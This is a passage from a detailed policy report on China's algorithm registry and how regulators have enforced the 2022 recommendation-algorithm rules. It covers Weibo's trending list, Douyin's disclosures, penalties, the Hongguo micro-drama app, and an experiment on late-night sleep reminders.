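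Pi and colleagues describe China's system as one of "regulatory verification" and contrast it with Britain's, where public bodies publish unverified entries about their own algorithms. But they acknowledge in their limitations section that outsiders cannot easily observe how Chinese regulators check technical submissions, whether they have the capacity to do so, or what procedures they follow. Their evidence of verification is therefore about how officials designed the system, rather than how it works in practice. If the review of ordinary feeds is a procedural check, even the design provides for little verification of them.

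Sheehan and Du make the best case for the registry despite this. Before it existed, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a basic picture of the important algorithms can show the CAC what information it lacks and give it a basis for further demands. They compare the registry with China's early internet controls, which many people called futile but the government tightened step by step until they served its purposes. The comparison has held up reasonably well for generative AI, where the CAC added a second procedure within about a year, but less well for feeds, whose owners still file under the Article 24 procedure of 2022.

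Filing may also make companies more careful even if nobody inspects them. A named employee has to answer for the algorithm, and a manager who must describe its risks in writing might think about them for the first time. This effect is plausible, but it depends on the company believing that a false or empty report could have consequences. The clearest outward sign of such consequences would be a filing cancelled under Article 33 for false materials, and neither Liu nor Pi and colleagues report one.

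## What can the public learn from the registry?

Outsiders cannot read the self-assessment reports, so they learn mostly from the short entries that the CAC publishes. The first 30 came out in August 2022. McGregor's *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms* (2022) quotes Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, as saying that she knew of no other country with "a public facing list of every piece of code" that manages people's online decisions. The list was unusual, but it contained no code and described each algorithm in a single sentence.

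### The first 30 entries

The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), is a table with a row for each algorithm and a column for each published field. Seventeen of the 30 algorithms make personalised recommendations. Four rank items for a chart or a news page, four search or filter, three handle deliveries, and two create or convert content (one turns voice messages into text).

The stated purposes are similar. Of the 17 entries for personalised recommendation, 16 describe software that suggests things the user "may be interested in". The other is for a recruitment app that matches people with jobs. Only two of the 17, those for the video app Douyin and the news app Yidian Zixun, mention viewing time among the data used to make suggestions.

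The fuller notices that companies write for the public were usually one page long in 2022, according to Sheehan and Du, with six short answers under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals".

Someone who wanted to know whether a feed was manipulative or addictive would probably start by asking what the company trains the software to maximise, how long people use it, how the company tested for addiction, and how many users have switched personalisation off.

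ByteDance's entry for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, covers recommendations of videos, picture posts, goods and services. The software draws on each user's clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. The same sentence also covers Toutiao and a second video app, Xigua. It lists the software's inputs but not what the software maximises. ByteDance could use viewing time to work out which clips a user enjoys and then stop after a few of them, or to keep the user watching for as long as possible. The sentence fits both uses, and it doesn't mention hours of use, addiction tests or opt-outs.

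Alibaba's entry for its shopping app Taobao is more revealing, because it lists where recommendations appear, including the home page, a browsing section and the page that users see after they pay. A suggestion on that last page can be useful (a case for the phone you just bought), but it reaches people who have just shown they are willing to spend, so it is also an obvious place to look for the "excessive consumption" that Article 8 mentions. To judge it, an outsider would need to know whether the software is designed to increase clicks, sales or purchases that people keep, and how much more people spend because of it. The entry explains only that the software uses browsing and search history. In another entry, Alibaba describes product rankings on its shopping app Tmall as "objective", which no reader can check.

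Tencent's entry for the top stories in its news app is the most candid of the 30. Tencent says the software selects high-quality news and ranks it "through intervention strategies". No other entry mentions intervention, although Article 11 requires every provider to have a mechanism for it. Tencent does not explain who intervenes or on what grounds, but readers at least learn that the order does not depend on popularity alone.

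### The Weibo formula

Weibo, a microblogging service similar to X, runs a "hot search" list of 50 trending topics. The site had more than 580 million monthly users in late 2024, and about 15,700 topics compete for those 50 places on an average day, according to *Forecasting user engagement and competing cascades in social media diffusion* (2026). A place on the list is therefore valuable to anyone who wants attention.

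In the registry, Weibo describes the list as ranking topics by data on users' searches, discussion and sharing. Its fuller notice contains a formula, which Sheehan and Du report:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

They comment that a person who knew nothing about Weibo's algorithm could more or less have guessed this. The formula also does not determine the order of the list, because it does not specify how Weibo converts counts, such as the number of shares, into "popularity" figures.

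Suppose that three topics compete for the top of the list. All the figures are invented, and the counts are in thousands.

| Topic | Searches | Posts | Shares | Interaction coefficient | Score if a share counts once | Score if a share counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about unsafe food | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 1,920 |
| Film star's wedding | 700 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 900 | 1,200 |
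| New railway line | 200 | 200 | 400 | 1.0 | 800 | 2,000 |

If every search, post and share counts equally, the food complaint leads and the railway comes last. If Weibo counts each share four times, the railway moves to the top, even though users have done nothing differently. The company might have a good reason for the change, such as evidence that shares are harder to fake than searches. Weibo's published formula would be accurate in both cases. The company could change the ranking just as much through the coefficient. Even if shares counted only once, a new definition of the interaction rate that cut the complaint's coefficient from 1.2 to 0.7 would move the complaint to last place.

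Staff could also move a topic by hand without changing the formula, and there is some evidence that this happens. Cui and Kertész (2023), in *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, tracked when topics appeared on the list, how long they stayed and how they rose and fell. They found anomalies, including topics that stayed at particular ranks, that probably came from the platform's intervention. This evidence is indirect, since they inferred the intervention from patterns in the rankings. Some fixed positions also have an innocent explanation, because labelled advertisements sometimes occupy the third and sixth places, according to *Attention dynamics on the Chinese social media Sina Weibo* (2021). The same paper says that Weibo's index takes account of the quality of the accounts doing the searching, to keep out fake popularity. The formula in the notice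 mentions neither the advertisements nor the quality of accounts.

Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, has disclosed more than the company did in its filing. At a forum in March 2025, he said that a partnership with news media had put more "positive energy" topics on the trending list since 2024 and given them extra traffic. According to his figures, reported in *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025), news media were the source of 96% of the social and current-affairs topics that trended in 2024.

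A reader who has only the entry and the formula can't tell whether Weibo is rigging the list for its own ends (a breach of Article 14), promoting official values on it (a duty under Article 11) or making a routine adjustment. On the four questions, Weibo discloses roughly what the list measures, but not how long people spend on it or whether anyone has studied compulsive checking. The question about opt-outs hardly applies to a site-wide chart.

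### What the registry contains now

In November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other bodies. About 87% were for generative AI, with 67.3% for services that companies offer directly to the public and 20% for technical support to other firms. The remaining 740 or so entries cover systems such as video feeds, shopping recommendations, search engines, trending lists and courier scheduling. The CAC set up the registry for recommendation software, but generative AI filings began to surge in mid-2023, and most people who consult it today will be looking at entries for AI chatbots and image generators.

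Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23), Baidu (19), the AI company SenseTime (16) and the chatbot maker Xiaobing (14). Those five account for less than 2% of the total, and 76% of the organisations had filed only once. Pi and colleagues interpret this as a few large firms followed by a long tail of small ones. That fairly describes who files, but the number of entries is a poor guide to influence, because Weibo's trending list counts as one entry and so does an app that offers parenting tips.

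For 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has published totals only for a different register, which covers generative AI services and results from the more demanding procedure for large models. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 services, and its local offices had registered another 955 that run on models already on file, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Many of these services are presumably also in the algorithm registry, so adding these totals to that registry's would count them twice.

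Pi and colleagues had to compile their own count because the CAC released its entries in batches, as Word documents, with no tool for searching across them (Britain's register of government algorithms has one). This changed on 9 November 2026 with a single filing system for algorithms, generative AI, synthetic media and blockchain services. The CAC's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) says the system is partly meant to make it easier for the public to look up filings. IT Home's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026) reports that people can search by company name, filing name or filing number.

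That is an improvement for someone who wants to check a particular app, but it helps less with general questions, such as how many shopping apps recommend more goods on the payment page. No search tool can find information that the entries leave out.

### The second wave of disclosure

Companies began to publish more in early 2025, after the CAC and three other agencies launched a campaign against algorithm abuses. Douyin went furthest. In April 2025 one of its engineers, Liu Chang, explained how the feed chooses videos. Wang Xiaowei (2025) reported the explanation in *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, an article for the financial newspaper Securities Times.

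Liu said that Douyin hardly relies on labels, although most people assume that it labels videos and users and then matches them. Neural networks estimate how likely each user is to respond to each video in certain ways, such as watching to the end or liking it, and the software recommends the videos with the highest probabilities. Li and colleagues reported that Douyin's president, Han Shangyou, had told the forum in March that the system has more than 100 objectives. Douyin had also opened a trial version of its Safety and Trust Centre, a website that explains its algorithms and content rules.

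This explanation gives much more detail than the 2022 entry, which lists the software's input data but not what the software predicts. It also casts doubt on the usefulness of users' right under Article 17 to choose or delete their tags. If Douyin's feed hardly uses tags, deleting them may change very little, and users had no way to know this until the company explained it.

The four questions are still mostly unanswered. A system with more than 100 objectives needs some way to set how much each one counts. The woman with the soap operas will probably see more of them if finishing a video counts for most, but she may see more recipes if a like does. Neither press account of Douyin's explanation gives the weights, figures for time spent, a test for compulsive use or the number of people who have opted out.

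Han said Douyin has so many objectives because a system with only one tends to push similar items again and again, and users soon tire of a feed with only one kind of content. Douyin therefore treats breaking up information cocoons as an important goal. This serves both the company and the regulator, since a varied feed keeps people in the app and shows them a wider range of content. But a feed that never gets boring is presumably harder to put down. Disclosures about variety may therefore reassure the CAC about cocoons without showing whether Douyin is less addictive, and more variety could even make it more addictive.

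Other companies published less. At the same forum, Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, said it allocates half of the traffic in its feed "to users", presumably meaning posts by ordinary people rather than celebrities and businesses. Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival, said it had published the rules for ranking its trending list and was explaining them to users through short videos. Weibo promised short labels that explain why a topic is trending, according to Wang Xiaowei. The setting for these statements was not neutral, because the CAC hosted the session and Douyin organised it with Guangming Online, the news site that published Li and colleagues' report.

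The most precise disclosure came from the delivery company Meituan and concerned its couriers. Meituan published its rules for estimating delivery times and said it would warn couriers after eight hours of work in a day and log them out after twelve. An outsider can check those limits by asking a courier. The companies with video feeds offered nothing as concrete for viewers, although Tencent mentioned that its video service reminds people to rest at night.

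According to Wang Xiaowei's article, some observers regarded the disclosures as publicity in disguise, because companies announced improvements without explaining their core rules and vouched for their own ethics without any third-party check. Yang Yong, an investment manager who follows the industry, argued that companies can fix problems such as rumours or fines for late couriers fairly easily, but that information cocoons may be harder to fix because they could be rooted in some platforms' business models. A researcher at CAICT, a state research academy, compared good disclosure to the leaflet that comes with a medicine. Such a leaflet covers the dose and side effects as well as the ingredients, whereas Douyin's explanation mostly describes what goes into its algorithm.

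In August 2025, publication became mandatory for some of these companies. Beijing's internet regulator ordered the large platforms it supervises to publish the basic rationale, objectives and operating mechanisms of their algorithms, and it collected the disclosures in a section of its official WeChat account, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025). The first batch included Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi.

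The order put the statements in one place and required them to include objectives, which the 2022 entries leave out. But Article 16 had already required much the same since March 2022. More than three years later, the regulator evidently did not think the companies had done this properly, or wanted it done more visibly. The order also applied only to companies under the Beijing office. Eighteen of the first 30 filing numbers carry Beijing's area code, so the order reached a large part of the industry, but it left out Taobao, whose number carries the code for Zhejiang province. Taobao's is the best-known shopping feed in the first list, and shopping feeds are the kind most relevant to overspending.

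### What thin entries are good for

Pi and colleagues defend the registry on different grounds. They concede that individual entries are often vague or minimal, but argue that the collection as a whole is valuable. Thousands of poor entries can still show how fast an industry is growing, which firms are active and where they are. In 2025, for example, Schaefer used the generative AI filings to study China's AI competitiveness. The AI company DeepSeek first appeared in the batch for June 2024, seven months before it released the model that made it famous. A reader could have learned from the registry that the company was preparing a public product, but not that it would matter more than the thousands of others.

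The argument works well for generative AI, where an outsider mainly wants to know who is building what. It is weaker for persuasive software, where the important facts are how many people a feed reaches and how it affects them. The registry gives Douyin's feed and a small app's feed one row each and leaves out most of this information.

Pi and colleagues also argue, as Sheehan and Du do, that the CAC can build on the registry. In August 2022 Angela Huyue Zhang told AFP, in a report carried by Modern Ghana, that regulators did not seem to have asked companies to change their algorithms and were "probably at the information collection stage". Since then officials have attached new duties to a procedure that companies already know, which is why Pi and colleagues call the registry "regulatory scaffolding". Their examples are the extension to generative AI and the rules on labelling AI-generated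 content, which officials added to the filing procedure in 2025. Without a registry, the CAC would have had to find the companies first each time it added a duty.

Research that Pi and colleagues review suggests that disclosure can also make people trust a system more than they should, and critics of algorithm registers elsewhere have called some of them "transparency theater". China's registry may be especially likely to have this effect on trust because companies must display their filing number prominently. A user could easily take an official number as a sign that someone has examined the feed and found it safe.

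The CAC has added very little to the public side of the registry. Pi and colleagues list six published fields for 2025, the same six as in August 2022. The extra information about feeds came from the companies' own announcements and from the order in Beijing. An easy improvement would be to publish each entry's number of monthly active users, which companies already report when they file. Weibo already announces its user numbers. Readers could then at least identify the few dozen algorithms that reach most of the country and ask about those first.

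## How have the rules been enforced?

The CAC has enforced the 2022 Provisions mainly through special campaigns. Outside the campaigns, officials have punished individual platforms, nearly always for the content they showed and hardly ever for how their software held users' attention.

### The 2022 campaign

The first campaign started on 8 April 2022, less than six weeks after the Provisions took effect, and ran until early December. The CAC's order to its provincial offices, translated by DigiChina as *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), required companies to compare their algorithms with the Provisions, fix any problems, appoint staff for algorithm security and file their algorithms. A joint inspection group led by the CAC would visit some companies, and local offices could visit others. Companies with incomplete or ineffective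 measures would get a deadline to improve them, and those that had broken the rules would face punishment.

The order twice calls for algorithms to spread "positive energy" and doesn't mention addiction or overspending. It also directs inspectors towards large platforms with strong "public opinion properties", so officials chose which platforms to inspect by much the same test that determines who must file.

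It is hard to tell what the algorithm campaign achieved, because there seems to be no separate tally for it. In March 2023 Niu Yibing, a deputy head of the CAC, gave totals for the previous year's 13 Qinglang campaigns combined. According to the Qingdao newspaper 青岛早报 (2023), officials had removed more than 54.3 million items of illegal or undesirable content, acted against 6.8 million accounts and taken down about 2,890 apps and mini-programs. The number of deleted items would be a poor measure of the algorithm campaign anyway, since a company can delete a million posts without changing how its feed ranks the rest.

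The registry was probably the campaign's most visible product. Officials had orders to press companies to file, and the first list of 30 algorithms came out in August, about halfway through the campaign. There was less visible progress on addiction. Niu listed short-video addiction among the problems that the CAC would work harder on in 2023, a year after Article 8 had banned algorithms that cause it.

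### The checklist of November 2024

The four agencies that had issued the Provisions (the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator) announced a second algorithm campaign on 24 November 2024. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) lists information cocoons, rigged trending topics, the treatment of delivery workers and higher prices for loyal customers among the campaign's targets. Companies had until the end of the year to inspect themselves. According to Lim's *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (2024), officials would review the results in January and could demand further changes by 14 February.

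This time the agencies supplied a checklist much more specific than the 2022 order. Cai Ming, a lawyer at the firm Guantao, goes through it in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考* (2025), an article written to help companies comply. The items on information cocoons and addiction go beyond the Provisions in several places.

| Subject | 2022 Provisions | 2024 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Interest tags | Users can choose or delete the tags used for personalisation | Companies may not force anyone to pick tags, must let users skip that screen, and must show them the tags in use |
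| Opt-out | Companies offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or a convenient off switch | The off switch works at once and doesn't affect normal use, and the app may not keep prompting the user to turn recommendation back on |
| Unwanted content | Nothing specific | Companies provide a "not interested" button, and similar content then appears less often |
| Repetitive content | Companies are encouraged to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items | Companies must have such measures and report on their results |
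| Addiction | Companies may not use models that lead users into addiction | Companies must have an anti-addiction mechanism, report on its results and cooperate with inspectors |

Under the Provisions alone, a video app could let a user switch off personalisation and then ask her every evening whether she wanted her old feed back. The rule against repeated prompts prohibits this. The requirement that the app keep working normally bars a company from making the opt-out so unpleasant that few people would stick with it. Even with both changes, the replacement feed can still favour clips that hold people's attention, which is the other gap in Article 17.

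The "not interested" button works well for content people dislike. The woman with the soap operas likes them, but she watches five when she meant to watch one. She would have to press the button on an episode she is enjoying. Most of the checklist's tools share this limitation because they rely on users to notice the problem and act on it when they are least likely to.

Only the anti-addiction mechanism could work without any effort from the user, and it is the vaguest item. Cai's account of it doesn't specify a number of hours, define addiction or list features to change. A company must report results but can apparently decide what counts as a result. It could report how many reminders it displayed, which is easy to count, or how many people stopped watching after seeing one, which is more informative but might embarrass the company.

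Cai interprets the requirement strictly. He thinks the mechanism must be visible and open to assessment and adjustment, and that a company can't refuse to explain it because its software is complex. He advises companies to describe their anti-addiction strategy in both the self-assessment report and the text they publish, with flow charts or pseudocode, and to keep the supporting data for inspectors. If companies followed this advice, officials would have something concrete about addiction on file. But Cai is a lawyer telling clients how to be safe, and his advice goes further than the wording he reports.

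The checklist sets firmer requirements on other subjects. A company with a trending list must log each topic's rank, the time, and the data used to calculate its popularity. An inspector could use those logs to check whether Weibo's list at a given time followed from the underlying data, which nobody can do with the published formula. Shopping platforms may not show different users different base prices for the same product, and must tell customers the real reason a coupon was unavailable. Officials can check these rules by comparing what the platform shows on two phones. Cai describes no comparable log for feeds, such as a record of how long people watch or how often they watch past midnight.

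### What the CAC found in May 2025

The CAC published its findings on 22 May 2025, more than three months after the deadline for corrections. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025) summarises them. Douyin had introduced a feature that lets users review their recent browsing and adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu had launched a similar tool, plus an "Explore More" button that takes users out of their usual content in one click. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also improved features for user choice, variety and transparency.

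An official then conceded that some of the features were not working effectively and that the quality of recommended content was still low, so feeds fell short of public expectations. MLex's *Chinese regulator to escalate oversight of online recommendation algorithms* (2025) reports the same admission. The admission deserves some weight because Chinese agencies usually end a campaign by announcing success, and the CAC had good reason to do so here. The official promised regular inspections.

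Dou's report describes features but doesn't cover how many people used the new tools, whether anyone spent less time on an app, how many companies had failed the January review, or any penalties. Almost all the improvements it lists are about variety, the campaign's first target. Variety also helps keep people in an app, so a company could satisfy this part of the checklist and find that its users stayed longer.

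The campaign produced changes where officials had asked for something specific. Meituan told Wang Xiaowei that it would phase out pay deductions for couriers' late deliveries by the end of 2025. In January 2026 the CAC took this approach further by starting to trial a negative list of bad practices for delivery, ride-hailing and similar trades. It published the first results that May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published results from implementing negative list of algorithms* (2026). A similar list for video feeds might include autoplay by default or paying users to watch. The closest equivalent so far is in the broadcasting regulator's rules on short dramas.

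### What officials have punished

The published penalties fall into four groups according to the offence, and one of the four appears to be empty.

Failure to file has led to very little enforcement. In March 2026 the internet regulator in Sanya, a city on Hainan island, summoned a company over lapses in algorithm security. It told the company to fix them immediately and complete its algorithm filing by a deadline, according to MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026). The provincial regulator did not name the company. One search found only this case, and the article's summary mentions no fine. Since app stores and business customers already ask for filing numbers, officials may seldom need to punish companies for not having one.

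Regulators have penalised much bigger companies over their trending lists. In September 2025, Beijing's internet regulator, under the CAC's guidance, acted against Weibo and Kuaishou because their lists contained too much celebrity gossip and trivia. Luo and Li (2025), in *Platforms punished for lack of oversight*, report that the regulator issued warnings, set a deadline for corrections and held the staff responsible to account. Toutiao faced similar action that month for displaying "inappropriate" content on its main list and related topics on its opening page. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025), the legal basis was a set of online content rules separate from the 2022 Provisions.

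In these reports, none of the companies was accused of rigging its list. Celebrity gossip tends to trend because many people look it up, so the offence seems to have been letting the list reflect that. Weibo had already tried hard to please officials. Li and colleagues reported that its chief executive said in March 2025 that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten had risen by 90% in the second half of 2024. Six months later, officials warned it over the gossip. The gossip had done Weibo's users little or no harm, so the case shows that officials were pursuing the other of the Provisions' two aims, not the protection of users.

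The largest enforcement figures are for AI-generated content. In a nationwide campaign in 2026, officials removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted fabricated news, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content harmful to minors. Some of this is manipulation in the strict sense, since an account that copies a public figure's face and voice works by hiding who is speaking. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Xinhua reports that chatbot companies have tightened their compliance, but it doesn't give a separate count of penalties for unlabelled material.

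One Chinese-language web search found no penalty for addictive design under Article 8. This is weak evidence by itself, because a single search could easily miss a notice on a provincial office's website, and the search was not repeated in English. Officials may also have given warnings in private. But the result fits the rest of the record, in which even penalties for feeds and trending lists were based on rules about content.

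Article 8 would be hard to use because an official would have to show that an algorithm had led people into addiction, which the law does not define. *短视频沉迷中的智能推荐算法反思与规制* (2025), a paper on short-video addiction by Yang and Pan of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, criticises the vague criteria for assigning responsibility and calls for a clear legal standard for recognising addiction. It also proposes continuous monitoring of algorithms. Without that, an official would have to argue about a ranking model's effects using the company's own description of it. By contrast, an official needs only a screenshot to show that a vulgar topic appeared on a trending list.

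### What the maximum fine is worth

Even if a case under Article 8 succeeded, the fine could be at most 100,000 yuan, which is almost nothing for a large company. Unlike EU law, Article 31 doesn't set a daily rate or tie the fine to turnover.

Hongguo, ByteDance's free short-drama app, is a useful test because it is the app most often accused of being addictive. In late 2026 an estimate circulated online that it earns 42 to 45 billion yuan a year. The table also includes much lower estimates because ByteDance's side has explicitly denied that figure, as a commentator writing as Xiang Ma notes in *红果短剧只想闷声发财* (2026).

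| Assumed yearly revenue | Revenue per day | Time needed to earn 100,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 45 billion yuan | 123 million yuan | 70 seconds |
| 42 billion yuan | 115 million yuan | 75 seconds |
| 4.2 billion yuan | 11.5 million yuan | 12.5 minutes |
| 420 million yuan | 1.15 million yuan | about 2 hours |

The conclusion holds despite the denial, because the company would earn back the maximum fine in a morning even if the circulated estimate were a hundred times too high.

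What matters for deterrence is the comparison with the profit from breaking the rule. A company that cares only about money will drop an addictive feature if

probability of punishment × cost of punishment > what the feature earns

Suppose a feature such as autoplay raises viewing time by 1%, and advertising revenue rises in proportion. With annual advertising revenue of 42 billion yuan, the feature brings in about 1.15 million yuan a day, or 420 million a year. The maximum fine equals about two hours of that added revenue, so more inspections can't make the feature unprofitable, even if they make punishment certain. The fine would have to be thousands of times higher to cancel a year's gain.

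### Summonses, removals and suspensions

The CAC has relied more on warnings than on fines. In 2022, it and its local offices investigated 8,608 websites and platforms under all the internet laws they enforce, and issued 6,767 warnings, according to Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023). Of these websites and platforms, they fined 512, or about 6%, and ordered 621 to suspend their operations or updates. They also had 420 apps shut down.

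Most cases begin with a summons, a formal meeting at which officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they expect. Officials held such meetings with more than 3,400 platforms in the first half of 2022, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s cyberspace watchdog reports ‘significant results’ in online platform regulation* (2022). A summons takes the state little effort and lets it make demands that aren't written in law. It works because managers know that harsher measures could follow. Holding individual employees to account, as the Beijing office did over the trending lists, probably adds to the pressure, because a manager will care about a mark on her own record even when a fine of 100,000 yuan is too small to matter to the company.

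Removal from app stores is the next step up. Officials had 177 apps removed in that same half-year. Removal stops new downloads, which can make a young app fail, but people who have already installed an app can usually keep using it. The threat is therefore weaker for an app that most of its potential users already have. ByteDance's Toutiao survived three weeks out of the stores in 2018.

Suspension also affects existing users. He Chi's *一刷起来至少两小时，全网戒不掉的红果怕“捧杀”* (New Weekly, 2026) reports that regulators made Hongguo stop adding new material for five days in late 2024 because it had not carried out management rules. The article doesn't mention addiction as a reason. On the circulated revenue estimate, a five-day halt today that cost the app a tenth of its income for those days would come to about 57 million yuan, the equivalent of some 575 maximum fines. That is still much less than the 420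 million yuan a year that the feature in the example earns. Hongguo also kept growing after the halt, from 52 million daily users in early 2025 to 177 million by the summer of 2026.

Officials' most serious threat is to close a service altogether. The broadcasting regulator did this to ByteDance's joke app in 2018, and any Chinese technology company will remember it. Investors also seem to take campaigns seriously. On the Monday after the CAC announced the 2024 campaign, Meituan's shares fell by 3% and Tencent's by 1.7%, while Hong Kong's technology index fell by only 0.3%, according to Lim. But Alibaba's shares rose by 1.6%, and one day's trading isn't enough to separate the campaign's effect from that of other news.

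These levers give the CAC plenty of power over companies, but so far officials have publicly used it against gossip, vulgarity and fake content. A platform that wanted to stay out of trouble would therefore hire more moderators rather than change its ranking model.

### Hongguo

Hongguo shows how much an app could grow while the addiction ban was in force. ByteDance launched it in August 2023, almost a year and a half after the Provisions took effect. It streams micro-dramas, serials with episodes of one to three minutes that usually end on a cliffhanger. The app is free to watch and funded by advertising. An episode starts as soon as the app opens, and the next one plays automatically. Until recently, viewers also earned coins, which they could exchange for cash, by signing in, watching dramas and completing tasks. The invented soap-opera app at the start of this report is similar, except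 that it didn't pay people to watch.

*红果开始给自己踩刹车了* (Gao Heng, 2026) reports figures from the research company QuestMobile showing that the app's monthly users rose from 168 million in early 2025 to 403 million in July and August 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the average user spent about 151 minutes a day in the app, more than on Douyin (133.5 minutes) or WeChat (98.3 minutes).

The figure of roughly 151 minutes is an average for people who open Hongguo on a given day. It comes from dividing QuestMobile's estimate of total viewing that summer, about 832 billion minutes a month, by 177 million daily users and 31 days. Averaged over everyone who uses the app at least once a month, the same total is about 67 minutes a day. The bank Nomura put the daily figure at 125 minutes for July 2026, with 168 million daily users. *Who's Afraid of "ByteDance Time"?* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nomura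 also used QuestMobile data, so the gap is puzzling. On either estimate, people who open the app on a given day watch for more than two hours on average.

An average doesn't show how many people have lost control of their viewing and how many are enjoying themselves. He Chi describes a viewer who watches for an hour and a half over lunch and on the commute and finds it relaxing and easy to stop. Another viewer posted a screenshot showing 10 hours and 23 minutes in one day and begged the app to add anti-addiction controls. Hongguo had about 41 million users over 50 in February 2026. He Chi notes that minors have a mode with time limits and payment blocks, while older people have no comparable protection. Article 19 of the Provisions requires companies to look after elderly users, but it focuses on preventing fraud and helping with everyday tasks.

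Pressure on Hongguo grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, the broadcasting regulator's new rules on micro-dramas took effect, including Article 37, which bars platforms from using algorithms that lead users into addiction or overspending, in nearly the same words as Article 8 of the Provisions. On 20 October the business magazine Caijing published the 151-minute figure. The next day Hongguo announced that it would stop offering coins to new users from 1 November and withdraw them from everyone by 31 December, though people could keep what they had already earned. Yicai's *红果短剧上线防沉迷提醒机制* (2026) describes two kinds of reminder that Hongguo confirmed on 23 October, one shown after a long spell of viewing and the other late at night. In both, a familiar character from a drama may look into the camera and suggest putting the phone down.

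The law may explain part of this decision, but the company also had commercial reasons to withdraw the coins. A source told Shanghai Securities News that the main purpose was to prevent addiction. Jiang Han, a researcher at the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, said that paying for growth makes less sense once an app is already among the largest in the country. Gao Heng adds that people who watch advertisements only to collect coins may be worth less to advertisers than the coins cost. Probably the company had both motives, and withdrawing the coins was the cheapest concession it could make.

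The change to the coins is still substantial, because paying people to watch is a very clear example of addictive design. The reminders are a smaller change. They don't stop the video, and the software that picks the next drama is the same as before. Hongguo has also promised to let users set their own reminder times. There are no figures yet on whether people watch less.

On 1 December the broadcasting regulator ordered all micro-drama platforms to remove cash incentives for watching by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China Cracks Down on Micro-Drama Boom, Tightens Safeguards to Protect Minors* (2026). Hongguo, the largest platform, had already agreed to do so by the same deadline. This is the clearest case in the record of Chinese officials banning a specific feature that keeps people watching, and the ban came from the broadcasting regulator rather than the CAC.

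Most of the enforcement against micro-dramas has still targeted content. By late October 2026, regulators had removed 68,000 of them that year, more than 90% made with AI, and Hongguo had dealt with over 20,000 low-quality or repetitive ones. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026) reports that the regulator's total for the year is in the hundreds of thousands when individual videos are counted. Removing bad dramas may well improve what people watch, but it doesn't affect how long they watch.

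State media have noticed the gap. In a commentary quoted by Xiang Ma, People's Daily Online blames the weights in the ranking model. It argues that highly emotional content will win as long as time spent and interaction count for most. It would add measures such as how often people save or rewatch a video and how much knowledge the video contains. The weights are the right place to look, but the new measures have problems too. People might rewatch something compulsively, and somebody would have to decide what counts as knowledge, which in China probably wouldn't be the viewer.

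Two commentators in Peng's article for Beijing Review made more practical suggestions in November. Pan Gaofeng, of Xinmin Evening News, asked whether autoplay could be off by default and the switch for personalised recommendation could be on the first screen. He also wanted algorithm filings to cover whether a design encourages "excessive screen time and prolonged scrolling", as well as whether the model breaks the rules. Jin Taiyan, writing for the People's Daily's opinion site, called for "unified, verifiable rules" and an early-warning system for apps that retain users abnormally well.

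Pan's proposal would change what companies have to report. From the fields known so far, the CAC could learn that Hongguo reaches some 400 million people a month, but not how long they spend on it. The 151-minute figure that started the argument came from a market-research company.

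## Do opt-outs and reminders change what people do?

Hongguo's reminders, in which a drama character suggests putting the phone down, are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce viewing. But a larger Chinese platform tested a very similar reminder in a randomised experiment in 2022, and the people who got it stayed up later.

### The sleep reminder

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed the experiment, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on an unnamed short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted the reminders as a matter of social responsibility, and the CAC's first algorithm campaign was under way at the time.

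The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. Users in both groups could come across the clips in the ordinary way, but between 1 and 5 a.m. the software raised the clips' ranking scores for the treatment group, making them more likely to appear. The increase ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so the experiment added at most one video to a feed that shows the average user about 400 a day.

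Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group.

| Outcome during the campaign | Whole treatment group | People who got a clip because of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
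| Time watching livestreams | No significant change | No significant change |

The effects in the last column are larger because most of the treatment group never saw a clip. The average user spends about 1.8 hours a day on this platform, so an extra 13.51% would be about 15 minutes. Time in the early hours of the morning nearly doubled.

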